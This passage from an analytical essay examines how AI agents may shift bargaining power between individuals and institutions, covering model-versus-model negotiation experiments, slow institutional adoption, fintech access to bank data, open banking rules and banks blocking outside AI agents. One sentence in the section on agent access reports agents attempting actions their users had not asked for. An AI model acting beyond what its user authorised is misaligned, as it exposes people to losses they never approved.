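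Kulveit thinks this would be worse than the world we already have, where a large corporation can hire better lawyers than you can. Today a company has to think with human brains, so on many questions you are up against the best person it has working on them, and you can sometimes outsmart that person. In his example of a lawsuit against "MegaCorp", you have a small, cheap model and the company has a much stronger one running at full power. He expects yours would lose. He admits that this isn't clear and that the field lacks a good theory of how gaps in ability affect bargaining. His group tried to study the question by experiment but had to cut the work to almost nothing for lack of money.

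His second point would hold even if every agent were equally capable. A company's agents can share information and work towards one goal, while a thousand individuals' agents serve people with different goals. He concludes that people also need something like a state that is committed to empowering them, though he would still rather they had agents than not.

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, distinguish gaps in whether people have an agent at all, how good it is, and how many they can run. A voucher of the kind Krier suggests would deal with the first gap and, if it were generous, some of the second. It would do little about the third, because an insurer could put thousands of agents on its disputes while a patient had one. Sharp and colleagues think that cheap agents might be good enough for most purposes if extra ability brings diminishing returns. They also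 discuss "universal basic agency", which would entitle every citizen to some AI help, but warn that a government that backed a single provider could lock people into it.

Krier's coalitions partly address the point about coordination. When an insurer refuses several people the same scan, they want the same thing, at least at first. But a debt buyer could break up a coalition of defendants with the tactic Galanter described, by forgiving the debt of whichever member has the strongest case. That member's agent, if loyal to her, should tell her to accept. Agents that served the group could refuse such offers, but then they would not be purely personal agents.

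Krier and Kulveit both want a state that protects people's rights. They disagree mainly about how much agents can do without the state's help, and experiments could test some of that.

### When AI models bargain with each other

Several groups have had stronger and weaker models negotiate, mostly over prices. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real belongings. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told its model Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then traded for them on the office's messaging platform with no human involvement. Anthropic ran four parallel markets. In two, everyone had Opus 4.5, its best model at the time, and in the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead.

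For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. The same broken bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was. People with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice, and they rated their deals about as fair as Opus users did (4.06 against 4.05 on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant fair to both sides). Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect.

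The participants were volunteers trading with their colleagues, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a bank or an insurer. But they didn't notice the effect, which is a problem for Krier's expectation that competition will remove bad agents because customers will abandon them, since customers can only do that if they can tell which agents are bad.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models haggle over real cars, homes and electronic goods. The buyer's agent had a budget, and only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. Compared with a baseline in which a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, played both sides, a weaker buyer paid 1% to 2% more and a weaker seller took in 7% to 14% less. These figures come from only 39 negotiations that every pairing completed. Across the whole experiment, the seller's model affected the price more than the buyer's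 did. If that also holds in lending or insurance, where the customer is the buyer, a company would gain more from upgrading its agent than a customer would from upgrading hers.

Weak models also made plain mistakes. The smallest model exceeded its user's budget in about 12% of cases, compared with under 2% for DeepSeek-R1. Some buyer agents told the seller how much they could spend, and the seller then asked for more than the list price.

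Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Their results partly support the idea that the stronger agent wins. When GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5.2 as the buyer against the same GPT-5.2 seller, the buyer's share of the gains fell from 37.9% to 35.2%. But ability did not predict the winner when the models came from different companies. Alibaba's best model kept only 27.3% of the gains when it sold to the best models from OpenAI and Google. Bargaining style might explain such results better than general ability. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash, which conceded faster than the other models as a buyer, won only 24.3% of the available gains.

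In Liang and Xu's experiment, the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the strongest. This is some of the best evidence for Krier's view that cheap agents will be good enough. As cheap models improve, they should stop making disastrous deals. A patient or borrower with a basic agent would then be much safer than one without an agent, though she might still get the smaller share of a sensible deal.

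The level of patience the researchers assigned to each agent had a much bigger effect than the model it ran on. When models from the same family bargained, the buyer got about 67% of the gains if it was the patient side and about 26% if the seller was. Insurers can usually afford to wait, while an injured person with rent to pay often can't. Liang and Xu point out that whoever deploys an agent chooses how patient to make it, so the injured person's agent could bargain as though she were in no hurry. In the experiment, though, each agent knew the other's setting. An insurer's agent would have to guess hers, and might guess well from her medical bills. She would also still have to get by during the delay.

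Bargaining agents compete for a share of the gains, but they can also increase the total by making better offers. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) reports that when AI delegates made offers in a negotiation among several people, the quality of all accepted trades rose, including trades that people had proposed without any AI.

None of these experiments involved an appeal or a lawsuit, where rules and evidence are supposed to decide the outcome, so their results apply more to settlement offers and loan terms. Even there, a good agent can give only limited help to someone who has no alternative. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports that buyer agents did worse when they faced a monopoly, whichever model they ran on. An agent for the woman in Los Angeles could look for another lender but not another court.

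## The view that slow adoption by many institutions keeps power dispersed

A bank that gains an advantage over its customers is still one of many banks. An AI company that wants to change how Americans borrow has to persuade those banks one at a time, and each may take years to change. People who hold this view see a safeguard in two separate facts, that institutions change slowly and that there are many of them.

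### Why a better model doesn't quickly change a bank

The best-known argument that change will be slow is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity, so "normal" does not mean minor. They separate four stages of technological change. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into a product for a particular job. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use the product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require firms to reorganise and governments to change laws. Invention can speed up a great deal without diffusion speeding up much.

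For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, factory owners who installed electric power saw little gain in efficiency. The gains came once they had redesigned their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Banks face a similar problem with AI. Much of what a bank's staff know is unwritten, so the bank has to find out by trial where a model helps, and the next bank may have to repeat the process.

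Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest change where mistakes have serious consequences. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, including predicting criminal risk and insurance risk. Most relied on statistical techniques that were decades old. A tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, illustrates why institutions are cautious. It did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly "predicting" something the doctor knew. FinRegLab reported that banks are reluctant to let generative AI decide on loans, which fits this pattern.

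### How fast firms are adopting AI

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades even if its capabilities advance quickly, so 2026 was a fair year to test their prediction.

The longest American series on AI adoption comes from a Census Bureau survey of businesses. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that 3.7% of firms used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023 and about 10% did by late 2025. The bureau then began asking about AI use in any business function, which raised the figure to about 18%. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports that the share on the new question rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, puts the recent average at 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees and between 21% and 24% for those with fewer than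 50. Comparisons over time may soon get harder again, because since 19 October the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence", the term a presidential order imposed.

Finance is adopting AI faster than most industries. In early May, 33.9% of finance and insurance firms used AI, against 19.8% of all firms, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of Census data from the previous winter, found rates of 50% to 60% among very large firms in finance, information and professional services. TechInformed reported that finance and insurance firms had underestimated how much their AI use would grow by mid-2026.

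Estimates of AI adoption depend on the method of counting as much as on the date. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared two estimates from late 2025. One put adoption at 18% of firms, and the other, from a survey that gave more weight to firms with more employees, put it at 78%.

Firms are adopting AI, but most use is shallow. In the winter Census data, 57% of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer functions. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69% of firms used AI, but executives used it for only 1.5 hours a week on average. Nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

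Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated this gap in a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, where they distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can give a feature to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but that is little indication of how many people use it or for what. They write that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day.

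The prediction of slow economic effects has held up so far, though large financial firms have taken up AI quickly. The figures so far fit both slow diffusion and the early part of faster diffusion. They also don't measure how much firms let AI decide, which matters most for power. The surveys would count Upstart, which automates most of its lending, the same as a bank that uses a chatbot to summarise meetings.

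Individuals often adopt AI before institutions do. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62% of Americans were using generative AI in May 2026, though only about a quarter of them used it daily. A defendant can ask a chatbot about a lawsuit right away, while a court needs a contract, a pilot and several rounds of evaluation before it can use one. For a while, slow adoption by institutions may therefore help the people who deal with them.

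Slow adoption can also move power out of public hands. Narayanan and Kapoor note that people already ask chatbots about tax and welfare rules because governments offer so little help with them. They warn that a government that adopts AI too slowly may leave basic functions to private companies, which are less accountable.

### From slow adoption to dispersed power

Narayanan and Kapoor make some of the claims behind the view that banks, courts and insurers protect the public from concentrated power by adopting AI, but they do not argue for the view itself. They expect people and organisations to stay in control of AI. They think its benefits and risks arise mostly when someone deploys it, which gives individuals, firms and policymakers many chances to step in. They also object to AI developers running automated organisations of their own alongside existing ones, and would rather see agents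 work inside the existing ones.

The rest of the argument is inference. Thousands of organisations stand between an AI developer and the public. Banks and insurers must hold licences, and they can be examined by regulators and auditors and sued by customers. If a developer's credit model began to favour customers of the developer's business partners, it would have to pass each bank's tests, and any bank that noticed could refuse the model or buy another. If the developer instead lent directly to the whole country, a single decision inside the company would be enough to introduce the same bias nationwide.

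Licences can affect which companies succeed. The United States has several regulators for self-driving cars. Cruise took more risks than its rival Waymo and had worse safety results, and Narayanan and Kapoor think losing its licence was a big part of why Cruise fell behind.

But institutions will only refuse what they don't want. Colossus, the program for valuing injury claims, spread among separately licensed insurers, and the large number of insurers did little to protect claimants. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves list concentration of power among the risks that become more important if AI is a normal technology, because they expect people and organisations to use it to advance their own interests.

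The argument also applies only to those who have to go through institutions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker doesn't need to wait for organisations to adopt AI before causing harm. Nor would a company or government that could get what it wanted with its own agents, without a bank's customers or a court's approval.

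### When many institutions buy the same model

Suppose a borrower is a good risk but has an unusual record, and any given lender has a 20% chance of wrongly refusing her. If she applies to five lenders and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five refuse her is 0.2 to the fifth power, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five use the same model on the same data, they all make the same mistake, and the chance rises to 1 in 5. If they use two models between them, it is 1 in 25. Her protection depends on how many different judgments the lenders make, which can be fewer than the number of lenders.

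Real lenders' mistakes were never independent, because lenders often look at the same credit file. Two banks can use the same language model and still make different decisions if they use it only to draft letters, or if each trains its scoring model on its own customers. The risk of shared mistakes is greatest when banks buy finished decisions from one supplier, which would also gain bargaining power over them.

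Shared models also create a security problem. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it to the 2000s, when so many computers ran Microsoft Windows that a worm exploiting one flaw could spread very widely. They argue that limiting powerful AI to a few companies would make this worse, because more applications would depend on the same few models. Shared models do have a small benefit for the public, since if fifty banks use one faulty model, a lawsuit or audit at one of them may expose the fault at all fifty.

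### Spreading authority on purpose

If power won't stay dispersed on its own, governments could try to keep it dispersed. Narayanan and Kapoor favour competition, openly available models and "polycentric" regulation, meaning several regulators instead of one. They admit that open models would be a mistake if people turned out to be unable to control AI, and suggest proceeding cautiously while staying ready to change course.

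Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, also want a polycentric system, but for nearly the opposite reason. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as a tool, while Parra-Orlandoni and her co-authors think some AI systems now hold power themselves and that policy should treat them as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They argue that some systems, including ones that determine loan approvals, now have effects like those of organisations, with very little human involvement, though they do not claim that AI is conscious or a person. They trace five kinds of power among the four actors: economic, epistemic (over what people know), narrative, authoritative and physical. Drawing on federalism and the separation of powers, they propose that each actor should check the others.

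Treating the scoring system as a separate actor in law could backfire for a rejected borrower. At present the lender has to give her its reasons and can't blame its software, but with that change it might try to. The paper is more persuasive about scale. Rights to an explanation or an appeal deal with one case at a time, so they can miss what a system does across a million cases.

Polycentric governance needs governments that can run it. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that it is a "tough sell" in the United States, where decades of accumulating veto points have weakened the government's ability to act. Having many points at which someone can block a decision makes it hard for anyone to seize control, but also hard for regulators to fix problems.

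### Power inside the institution

Power is also dispersed within institutions, because clerks, loan officers and claims adjusters can object to an order, delay it or make an exception. Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, expects this to change. Today a chief executive's order loses something at each layer of management. Ball wrote in 2025 that executives would be able to have thousands or even millions of AI agents carry out an order in unison.

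Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi doubt that slow adoption by many institutions keeps power dispersed. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they describe AI as a "social technology", a systematic way of reorganising relations among people, which works by simplifying, as markets and bureaucracies do. A price or a grain grade leaves out most of the detail so that strangers can deal with each other, and what it leaves out may hurt some groups more than others.

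AI agents would simplify too, so they would not give a leader perfect control. Organisations also have conflicting goals, and staff at every level work out compromises that no formula can produce. And people adapt to how they are measured. When Chinese leaders judged provincial officials by economic growth, officials learned to manipulate the growth statistics. If leaders start to rely on AI-written assessments, Farrell and Shalizi expect officials to influence the documents the AI reads. Their "hesitant bet" is that bureaucracies using language models will be harder to control than critics fear or supporters hope.

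They do think something is lost when a model replaces a human official. An official who meets a strange case may rethink what the rule is for, while a model applies the boundary it learned in training, sometimes with great confidence. So a patient whose illness doesn't fit the usual categories would be worse off.

The law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue that institutions work through everyday dealings between people, who learn from each other, take intellectual risks and challenge the way things are done. They say AI systems erode expertise, short-circuit decisions and isolate people from each other. Hendrix (2026), introducing an interview with them in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, explains that this doesn't depend on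 anyone misusing the technology.

If they are even partly right, counting institutions is a poor way to measure how dispersed power is. A court could keep its judges and rules while its staff stopped reading files closely and forgot how to tell when an AI recommendation was wrong. The number of courts would stay the same, but they would exercise less independent judgment.

Their main subjects are the rule of law, universities and the press, so the argument applies more directly to courts than to banks, where scoring formulas replaced much of the loan officer's judgment long before chatbots. Even for courts, the argument depends on existing judgment being good. The Los Angeles court was already granting default judgments it should have refused, and the law students in the trial there did better with an AI assistant than without one.

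That trial was too short to show what happens to a clerk who has accepted a program's recommendations for three years. A court could find out by having staff review some files without the tool every few months and checking whether they get worse at it. Much probably depends on how easy it is to disagree with the tool. Court staff can overrule the Los Angeles assistant themselves, but adjusters who needed a supervisor's permission to depart from Colossus always had less trouble if they agreed with it.

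## Fintech companies and banks: who set the terms of access

From about 2010, well before chatbots, a wave of fintech companies, meaning technology firms that offer financial services, told customers they would replace slow and expensive banks. Most of them still needed a bank's licence, customers or data, so their record is a reasonable test of whether an outsider who depends on an incumbent's permission can change the incumbent.

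Simple, one of the best-known early fintech companies, offered a current account through an app, without the fees people disliked. It had no banking licence, so a small bank called The Bancorp held its customers' money. The Spanish bank BBVA bought Simple for $117 million in 2014 and closed it in 2021. Internet-only banks had earlier failed to displace the old banks, which put their own services online. According to Open Banker's *Who Does the Agent Work For?*, pundits in 1999 predicted that newcomers such as NetBank and Wingspan would dominate retail deposits within a decade, but none of them survived as an independent company.

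### Borrowing a bank's licence

A company with no banking licence can lend through a partner bank. A borrower applies on the company's website, and the company's software decides the application using rules the bank has approved. The bank makes the loan and, often within days, sells it to the company or to investors. Federal law lets a bank charge customers in other states the interest rate its home state permits, so the company can offer the same loan nationwide instead of following each state's rate caps.

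Fintech companies that offer current accounts also work through a partner bank, which holds the deposits and shares with them the fees that shops pay on debit card purchases. US law caps those fees only for banks with at least $10 billion in assets, so smaller banks have more to share.

Either the fintech company or its partner bank can end their contract, and a regulator can force the bank to end it. States sometimes argue in court that the fintech company is the real lender and must obey state caps on interest rates. But many small banks compete for these partnerships, so a fintech company with millions of customers can usually find another partner. The biggest banks, which had the most to lose from these companies, could not block them.

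Customers carried some of the risk. Synapse, a company that connected fintech apps to partner banks, went bankrupt in 2024. Its records did not match the banks', and more than 100,000 people lost access to their money. The bankruptcy trustee estimated that $65 million to $96 million was missing. Regulators are still changing the terms. PYMNTS's *FDIC Proposal Details How Banks Can Pay FinTechs in Deposit Deals* (2026) describes a November proposal from the federal deposit insurer that would affect banks paying fintech companies to run deposit programmes for trusts and retirement plans.

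Several of the more successful lenders eventually got banking licences of their own. LendingClub, which had made its loans through WebBank in Utah, completed its purchase of Radius Bank in 2021. SoFi bought a small California bank the next year, and Upstart has applied for a charter. These lenders cooperated with banks until they could afford to become banks themselves, whereas speech recognition firms with disruptive technology tended to compete first and license their technology later. Getting a licence seems to have changed LendingClub at least as much as the company changed banking. It began by letting ordinary people fund each other's loans, but stopped shortly before it bought Radius.

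### Selling software to banks

In 2015 JPMorgan Chase agreed to use software from OnDeck, an online lender to small businesses, to make fast loans to its own customers. In 2019 the bank stopped making new loans this way, and OnDeck sold itself to another lender the following year. The pandemic probably did more to force that sale than the loss of JPMorgan. The bank kept its customers and had gained about three years' experience with the product, while OnDeck lost its most prominent partner. Upstart has many partners, so it is less exposed to any one bank's decision.

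*How Do Banks Interact with Fintech Startups?* (Hornuf, Klus and colleagues, 2021) uses hand-collected data on the largest banks in Canada, France, Germany and Britain. Banks with a clear digital strategy or a chief digital officer were more likely to form alliances. Most alliances concerned a particular product, and banks were more likely to take a financial stake in small fintech companies than in large ones. This suggests that banks mostly used alliances to carry out plans they already had. The study covers who forms alliances, but finding out whether the alliances changed anything for customers would require data on prices and market shares.

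Banks could also copy fintech products. The app Venmo had made it easy to send money to a friend by phone, and in 2017 a group of large American banks launched Zelle in response, a jointly owned service built into their own apps. Their customers got free, fast transfers, which gave them less reason to leave.

### Challengers that had their own way in

Mortgages are a useful comparison because an American lender can make them without a bank's permission. It needs state licences, and it can sell most ordinary mortgages to investors with a guarantee from a government-backed body.

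Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018), in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, found that nonbank lenders nearly doubled their share of new American mortgages between 2007 and 2015, with online fintech lenders growing especially fast. They studied four changes that made regulation more burdensome for banks, such as higher capital requirements, and that affected some areas more than others. Banks lent less where the new burdens were heaviest, and nonbank lenders filled part of the gap. Using a model of the market, they attributed about 60% of nonbank lenders' growth to regulation and about 30% to technology. Fintech lenders also charged a premium of 14 to 16 hundredths of a percentage point, or $420 to $480 a year on a $300,000 mortgage, which borrowers seem to have paid for convenience.

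So even with their own way into the market, these lenders grew largely because regulators had held the banks back. In their slides *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry*, Babina, Buchak and Gornall (2022) point out that fintech companies succeeded with government-backed mortgages and pandemic loans to small businesses. They did less well with "jumbo" mortgages, which are too large for the usual guarantee, so the lender needs to know more about the borrower. The fintech companies lacked that customer data.

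Nubank, founded in Brazil in 2013, is the clearest example of a challenger that became a rival to the big banks. A few large banks dominated Brazilian banking and charged high fees, and Nubank began with a credit card that had no annual fee. Brazilian shops usually wait about a month for card payments, so a card company can often collect from its customers before it has to pay the shops. It therefore needs less funding than an American card company would. A 2013 law also created a type of regulated payment company that did not have to be a bank. Nubank passed 100 million customers in 2024, most of them in Brazil.

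The American brokerage app Robinhood, which also had its own licence, changed its industry's prices by charging no commission on share trades. In October 2019 Charles Schwab and other large brokers cut their commissions to zero. A month later Schwab agreed to buy its rival TD Ameritrade. Customers paid less, and the industry became more concentrated.

These companies did better than Simple or OnDeck, but strong companies also get licences more easily, so the comparison can't show how much the licence itself mattered.

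### Reading the customer's account

Lenders and budgeting apps often want to see a customer's bank account, and data aggregators such as Plaid and Yodlee supply the connection. At first the aggregators mostly used "screen scraping", in which the customer hands over her bank password and software uses it to log in and copy what is on the page. Many banks now offer an application programming interface (API), which lets another company's computers request data without the customer's password.

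A bank can block a scraper or refuse to renew a contract for its API. Babina, Bahaj and colleagues (2024) mention that Fidelity and PNC stopped supporting Plaid in late 2023, and that one budgeting service reported a median connection success rate of 44% for Yodlee at Canadian banks. They also explain that each bank has a monopoly on its own customers' records, so it will tend to charge too much for access and sell too little of it. Banks also can't easily strike deals in advance with fintech companies that don't exist yet.

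In January 2020 the card network Visa agreed to buy Plaid for $5.3 billion. Plaid was planning a way for people to pay shops straight from their bank accounts, which would have competed with Visa's debit cards. The US Justice Department sued to stop the purchase that November. Its complaint quoted Visa's chief executive describing the deal as an "insurance policy" against a threat to the debit business. The companies gave up the deal in January 2021, and a few months later investors valued Plaid at more than twice what Visa had offered. The lawsuit kept Visa from owning Plaid but did not give Plaid a right to any bank's data.

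### An American right with no rule in force

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, gives consumers a right to electronic information about their financial products. The details depend on rules that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) finished only in October 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* explains that the rule covered banks with at least $850 million in assets. These banks would have to give a customer, or a third party the customer authorised, 24 months of transactions and the terms of the account, free of charge.

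Bank groups sued as soon as the rule came out. The CFPB's new leaders, who took over in 2025, then decided to rewrite it. In *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* (2025), they asked for comments on four issues, including fees and who can act as a consumer's "representative". A federal court froze the compliance deadlines that year, according to Southwest Policy, which opposes the rule.

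The bureau sent a new proposal to the White House for review in August 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026). The proposal was still under review in October, according to Bloom Credit (2026), a company that sells data services to lenders. The bureau had not published the text, but PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026) reported that the bureau was considering letting banks charge for requests beyond a set number of free ones. Berry's *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (2026) reported that experts expected either the banks or the fintech companies to sue, depending on the fees.

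In July 2025, while the rule was in doubt, JPMorgan told aggregators that they would have to pay for customer data. Shares in fintech and payments companies fell on the news, with PayPal down as much as 6.5%, according to Bloomberg Government's *JPMorgan Tells Fintechs to Pay Up for Customer Data Access*. The bank's argument was about cost. Aggregators requested data several times a day even when customers were not using the app, according to an internal memo quoted in Advisor Perspectives' *In JPMorgan’s Data Deal With Plaid, the Giants Cement Their Position* (2025).

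In September, Plaid agreed to pay JPMorgan for access to customer data. By November, JPMorgan had contracts with Plaid, Yodlee, Morningstar and Akoya, which account for more than 95% of the data requests it receives from third-party apps. "The free market worked," a spokesman said, according to Payment Expert's *JPMorgan Chase to charge fintechs for customer data access* (2025).

The fintech companies had just lost most of their legal protection. In the earlier bargaining example, a right to data raised a start-up's share without changing the contract's other terms. When that right weakens, the price shifts in the bank's favour and the apps keep working, so someone using a budgeting app would probably have noticed nothing. Other companies took advantage too. eMarketer's *Schwab, Fidelity, JPMorgan continue the data access crackdown* describes financial firms revising their agreements in their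 own favour.

American Banker's *JPMorganChase reaches deal to charge Plaid for customer data* puts the fees at fractions of a cent per request and reports that JPMorgan received 1.89 billion requests in one month. At that monthly volume, a fee of a tenth of a cent would bring in about $23 million a year, and a fee of half a cent about $113 million.

How much a fee matters depends on what the app does. A lender that looks at an applicant's account once would pay almost nothing. An app that checks an account four times a day makes 1,460 requests a year, which would cost $7.30 at half a cent each, a lot for a free app. A personal AI agent that monitors its user's accounts would face similar fees. Plaid told American Banker that it would not pass the fees on to its 7,000 clients. A smaller aggregator might not be able to absorb them, so the Advisor Perspectives column is probably right that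 the deal strengthened Plaid as well as JPMorgan.

### Britain and the European Union

In 2017 Britain's competition regulator ordered banks to let customers share their account data with authorised third parties by 2018, at no charge to the third parties. The order also required banks to let customers authorise those companies to make payments from their accounts. An EU law known as PSD2 created a similar system for payment accounts. Under either set of rules, a bank can't respond to a rival's growth by raising the price of the data covered.

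Babina and colleagues examined policies in 168 countries and found that 49 had adopted their main open banking measures by October 2021. Of the countries that had decided whether to require data sharing, 88% required banks to share customer data, but only 18% required the companies receiving it to share their own data in return. This difference may matter if the receiving company is a large technology company that knows far more about the customer than the bank does.

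The European right of access under PSD2 does not cover savings accounts, mortgages or insurance. In 2023 the European Commission proposed extending data sharing to products like these and letting the firms that hold the data ask for reasonable compensation. Europe and the United States may therefore end up closer on fees than they were in 2024, though European firms that charged a fee would still have a legal duty to share the data.

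### Who gained when the data opened up

The best evidence on the effects of such a right comes from British small businesses. A separate scheme required nine large banks to share small business customers' data with other lenders if the customers consented. Sharing began in 2017 and applied only to businesses with annual sales below £25 million. Babina and colleagues compared businesses with sales between £10 million and £25 million to larger businesses with sales of up to £40 million, in the three years before sharing began and the three years after.

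Eligible businesses' chance of borrowing from a new lender in a given year rose by 1.36 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rate of 5.3%. All of the increase came from customers of the nine banks that had to share data, so it is hard to attribute to anything else. The clear gains were in borrowing from non-bank lenders, and businesses that borrowed from them later paid less interest.

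Businesses without an earlier lending relationship had no measurable gain. The new lenders used the data to find customers the banks had already judged to be good risks. This created competition for the banks but did not reach people the banks had turned away.

Whether consumers benefit is less certain. In a 2020 survey, 13% of British consumers who knew whether they used open banking services said they did. Those who used them for credit were over 10% more likely to have a credit card or a personal loan. But people who want credit are more likely to sign up, and the analysis could only partly adjust for that. In *Open banking and customer data sharing*, Nam (2022) studied fintech borrowers at a German lender and concluded that open banking improved financial inclusion. The vast majority of applicants who shared a credit report with the lender would not also share their bank data, so it is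 unclear how many people could benefit.

Investors expected more competition. In 21 countries with good data, fintech companies attracted more venture capital after an open banking policy passed. For the median country, the estimated increase was about seven deals and $125 million a year. Investment rose in payments and consumer finance as well as lending, but not in cryptocurrency, where bank records are of little use. However, venture capital reflects what investors hope for, and most start-ups fail.

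Open data can also hurt borrowers, but in the following example it should help them. Suppose 80 of 100 loan applicants would repay and 20 would not. Their bank can mostly tell which is which, but a fintech lender can't. If the fintech lender offers all 100 the same rate, the bank can slightly undercut it for the 80 and leave it with the 20. The fintech lender therefore charges a high rate or stays away, and the bank can charge the 80 almost as much. If the applicants share their data and the two lenders become about equally good at judging who will repay, competition should bring the rate down.

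He, Huang and Zhou (2023), in *Open Banking: Credit Market Competition When Borrowers Own the Data*, show how sharing bank data with fintech lenders can go wrong. A fintech lender with better technology might use the data to judge borrowers much more accurately than the bank can. The bank would then be left with the bad risks and would pull back, so borrowers would have exchanged one dominant lender for another. Letting borrowers choose whether to share their data doesn't fully protect them, because lenders may assume that anyone who refuses is a bad risk. The paper shows that the lending industry as a whole could gain while every borrower loses.

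Babina and colleagues reach a more hopeful result with a model fitted to real data. In it, about 60% of the safest borrowers share their data and almost none of the riskier ones do. Lenders treat people who don't share as worse risks, yet in the British version everyone gains. This result depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that new lenders can enter the market, whereas He, Huang and Zhou study a contest between one bank and one fintech lender. The second is that many people keep their data private for reasons unrelated to their finances, so refusing to share is only weak evidence of risk. A country with few new lenders, or one where nearly everyone shares, would have more reason to worry.

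### Terms for customers' AI agents

The contest over access has started again with AI agents. In October 2026 several large American financial firms said they were keeping outside agents out of customers' accounts. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi does not let other companies' agents log in or make transactions, though customers can still give certain open banking providers read-only access. Bank of America is limiting agents until it has worked out who is liable for payments they authorise, and wants a human to approve transfers out of an account. JPMorgan is keeping outside agents out while it builds its own tools. *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (Dunya News, 2026) also lists Morgan Stanley and Schwab among the firms keeping agents out.

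The security concern is real. Some customers have given agents their bank passwords, much as people once did with screen scrapers, and Axios reported that some agents had tried to do things their users hadn't asked for. American rules limit customers' losses from unauthorised electronic payments, but they generally don't protect customers who gave their password to someone who misused it. Beliūnas (2026), in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, reports that from 24 November Wells Fargo would treat an agent's actions as the customer's own.

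Banks also have money at stake. The average American checking account pays 0.1% interest, and an economist at the investment firm Apollo warned that AI assistants could automatically move idle cash into accounts paying between 3.3% and 5%. On $10,000, that would earn at least $330 a year instead of $10. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on that money would cost them about $47 billion a year, nearly half their combined earnings. The economist also warned that losing these cheap deposits, which banks use to fund loans, could affect the wider financial system.

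A bank's restrictions on AI agents can help show whether it is mainly worried about fraud or protecting its deposits. A bank worried mainly about fraud could let an agent move money between a customer's own accounts if she approved each transfer. A bank that refused even this would probably be protecting its deposits. In 2021 Britain's competition regulator told the country's nine largest banks to let authorised companies move money automatically between a customer's own accounts, within limits she sets. An AI agent working through such a company could legally make the transfers that American banks fear.

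American regulators seem to side with the banks for now. Albu reports that they have privately welcomed the restrictions, although officials think the law may need to be clearer about how customers authorise agents and who pays when something goes wrong. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect the dispute to reach the courts.

The card networks have been more welcoming to AI agents, but they set the conditions. In 2025 Visa and Mastercard each launched systems for agents that shop for people. The network verifies the agent and issues it a token, which replaces the card number and can carry limits on how the agent spends. This is safer than handing over a password, and it lets the card network decide which agents can pay. The banks may follow. Beliūnas predicted that they would block unidentified agents, build their own and later sell access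 to outsiders. He reports that they have done the first two and are negotiating the third.

If the CFPB's new rule excludes AI agents from its definition of a consumer's "representative", or lets banks charge for every request beyond a small allowance, an agent will be able to read its user's account only on terms the user's bank accepts. Even a rule that favored agents would grant them less than the British one does, because section 1033 covers information and gives an agent no right to move its user's money.

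## Algorithmic credit scoring: who gained and who did not

Lenders want to see an applicant's bank account partly because it helps them predict whether she will repay. Economists have studied for decades who gains when such predictions improve, but they have mostly measured approvals, interest rates and defaults, and few studies measure power directly.

### From data to a decision

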